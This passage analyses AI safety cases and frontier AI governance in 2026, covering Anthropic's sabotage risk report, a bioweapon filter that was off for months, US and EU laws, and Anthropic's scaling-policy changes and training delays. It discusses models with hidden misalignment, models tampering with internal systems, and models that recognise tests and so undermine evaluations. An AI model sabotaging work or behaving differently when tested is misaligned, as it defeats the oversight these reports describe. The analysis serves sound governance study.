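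John Rushby and Robin Bloomfield have answered the first complaint by changing the method to require writers to record "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim might be false, and deal with each one. A separate team can also write an opposing case. Haddon-Cave's remedy was to keep safety cases but make them shorter, have the people who run the system write them, and rename them "risk cases". These are improvements, though the experiments on assigned dissent suggest that an opposing team will do better if its members really doubt the system. Leveson's second complaint remains unanswered, because the offshore record does not show the effect of safety cases separately from that of other factors.

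### Safety cases written for AI

Early AI safety cases were mostly templates. In 2024 Goemans, Buhl and colleagues published one for arguing that a model is too weak at hacking to cause serious harm. Such an argument is fairly easy to test but stops holding as models improve. After that, a developer has to argue that its safeguards work or that the model will not try to cause harm, and both are harder to show.

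Anthropic has written several safety cases about real models. It said it published a sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 because ruling out that a model had reached its automated-research threshold had come to rely more on subjective judgement than it liked. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also covers unreleased models. Its section on sabotage is a safety case, although it is not labelled as one, and has eight main claims. These include that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and that severe, unknown misalignment throughout a model (goals its developers did not intend and have not noticed) is "very unlikely".

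That last claim has four supports. Experience with earlier models and tests of the current ones make such misalignment "unlikely", while two arguments about how training produces bad goals make it only "somewhat unlikely". Four moderate pieces of evidence can add up to strong evidence if they are independent. But these could fail from a common cause, as backup generators can. A model that recognises when it is being tested could undermine several of them at once, since past experience also comes partly from tests. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations.

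The wording is also imprecise. Anthropic claims that catastrophic harm from this kind of misalignment is only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. A reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean 5 per cent and "somewhat likely" to mean 60 per cent would put the chance that misalignment exists and mitigation would fail at 0.05 × 0.4, or 2 per cent. A reader who takes them to mean 1 and 70 per cent would put it at 0.3 per cent. Readers could therefore agree with every claim in such a report and still disagree about the risk by a factor of about seven.

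The August report contained bad news, as the Nimrod case should have. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk that models would tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low" after security incidents, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). It also disclosed that its filters against bioweapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported that the gap lasted 11 months and that Anthropic downgraded its February verdict as a result. Contractors are less worrying than the general public, but about 400,000 exchanges a day took place without a safeguard the company had been counting on. A reviewer should therefore ask for proof that each safeguard is switched on before asking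 how well it works.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects to making safety cases the main way of slowing AI development. Westover argues that nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that a model capable of great harm is safe, so auditors would have to rely on loose judgement while companies pressed them to approve. The companies would then carry on as before with "a stamp of approval". Westover adds that a rule about releases would not stop a spy from stealing an unreleased model. This is a good argument against relying on safety cases alone, but a weaker one against requiring them, because an auditor who can reject a poor case is in a better position than one who never sees it.

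### What the law requires in late 2026

Three laws now make parts of AI safety frameworks mandatory. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and its code of practice gives them an approved way to comply. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the Act also binds companies that do not sign.

| | EU Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
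|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Duties since August 2025; the European Commission can fine companies since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | The governor signed it in December 2025; due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Scenarios and modelling | Developers write risk scenarios, model the path to harm, and estimate its probability and severity | Developers publish how they assess catastrophic risk, with no set method | Developers publish a safety framework, with no set method |
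| Reporting | A report on each model to the EU's AI Office, and serious incidents | A summary with each new model, regular summaries to the state of risks from internal use, and critical incidents | Safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

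Only the European code requires something close to the methods in the earlier sections. Developers who sign it must also decide what level of risk is acceptable before they assess a model against that level. The American laws mainly hold companies to what they have published. California, for example, forbids large developers from making materially false statements about whether they follow their frameworks. But a developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

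Companies have also separated the documents they write to comply with the law from their voluntary policies. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework for the Californian and European rules and kept its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond them. Anthropic also handles SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk in separate documents. A state may therefore find it harder to enforce a promise that appears only in a voluntary policy.

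### Whether the frameworks bind

Outside assessors have given low marks to both the frameworks and the companies' wider safety efforts. In 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues of SaferAI scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from established risk management, with results from 8 to 35 per cent. A framework combining the best parts of all twelve would have scored only 52 per cent. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ for safety overall and Google DeepMind a C. No company got more than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. Both groups want tougher rules, and their criteria reflect that. The SaferAI scores also assess only the written frameworks, not whether companies followed them.

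Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, but Anthropic still changed some of its details. On 14 May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that one security standard had to resist. Eight days later it applied that standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. The change was small because the old text already excluded some insiders, but NASA's rule for turbine blades also loosened in small steps. Anthropic had earlier reported finishing one set of tests three days late, and then extended the interval between tests from three months to six. It argued that the delay had produced better tests, which is plausible.

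The February 2026 rewrite went much further. Anthropic separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and stopped promising to follow those recommendations on its own. Its reason was a collective action problem. If one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one loses influence and the ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

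GovAI thought that, on balance, it was better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it would not follow in practice. That view is fair, and Anthropic's reasoning could be correct, but every developer can make the same argument, whether or not it is the careful one, and OpenAI already does in its exception for rivals. If each company's caution depends on the others', none has to be cautious first. Nuclear operators avoid this problem because a regulator applies the same limits to all of them, and no plant may skip an inspection because another plant is less safe.

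Anthropic kept one firm commitment, which applies when it is clearly ahead. If it has or will soon have a model past the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. That condition is unlikely to be met in a close race. Anthropic has replaced its other commitments with reports and public goals that it grades itself. Some of those goals are easy to check. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October, almost three months early, the company met a goal to find more ways around its weapons filters than hundreds of outside bounty hunters had.

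A company crosses the automated-research threshold if AI doubles the pace of progress, which Anthropic defines as two years' progress in one. If computing power and efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, ordinary progress is a factor of 9, and double the pace is 9 × 9 = 81. On 9 November Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not crossed the threshold. The next day it stated in a securities filing that the company had met it, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true. But compulsory outside review depends on whether a *model* has crossed the threshold, so the wording leaves it unclear when the first such review is due.

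On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company wanted time to improve security and alignment, and moved more than 100 technical staff to projects such as alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research on making AI more capable.

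These steps put the company at some competitive disadvantage. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. The steps show that Anthropic will sometimes wait without being forced to, which counts against the view that dropping the old promise meant it would never pause. They are weaker evidence that its framework binds the company, since executives chose the delay and can choose differently next time.

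Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated for the AI Futures Project that the six-week delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, about 5 to 7 per cent of the delay. Other research would continue during the delay, so the training run would start later but with a better recipe. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the effect. The waiting period has a larger effect in these calculations, if Anthropic keeps to it throughout.

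| Measure | Estimated delay | Until |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | 2–3 days (Lifland) | Dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait after each model | About 2 weeks (Lifland) | AI research is fully automated |
| 14-day wait after each model | 37 days (Gould and Bostock) | Superintelligence |
| 60-day wait after each model | 126 days (Gould and Bostock) | Superintelligence |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their figures do not independently confirm Lifland's. Under an earlier version of that model, the speed-up its builders reported in November had less than a 4 per cent chance of happening. The exact numbers deserve little trust, but the reason a short delay to one training run has a small effect does not depend on them. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic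 is willing to pace the frontier*, reaches a similar conclusion without a model. If six more generations of Claude separate today's systems from the most dangerous ones, six 14-day waits add up to 84 days.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still rejects a full pause, partly because he fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. He wants laws that require risk assessments, outside testing and a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days for every leading company, and that let the government block dangerous models. Lifland supports most of this but thinks making the risk very small would take years of slowdown and an agreement with China. Such a law would at least address Anthropic's stated reason for dropping its promise, because its American rivals would have to wait too.

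Anthropic also said it wanted better security and alignment before training began, and the length of the delay only partly measures that. It could make its progress easy to judge by publishing the tests its security and alignment work must pass before January, and committing to wait longer if the work fails them.
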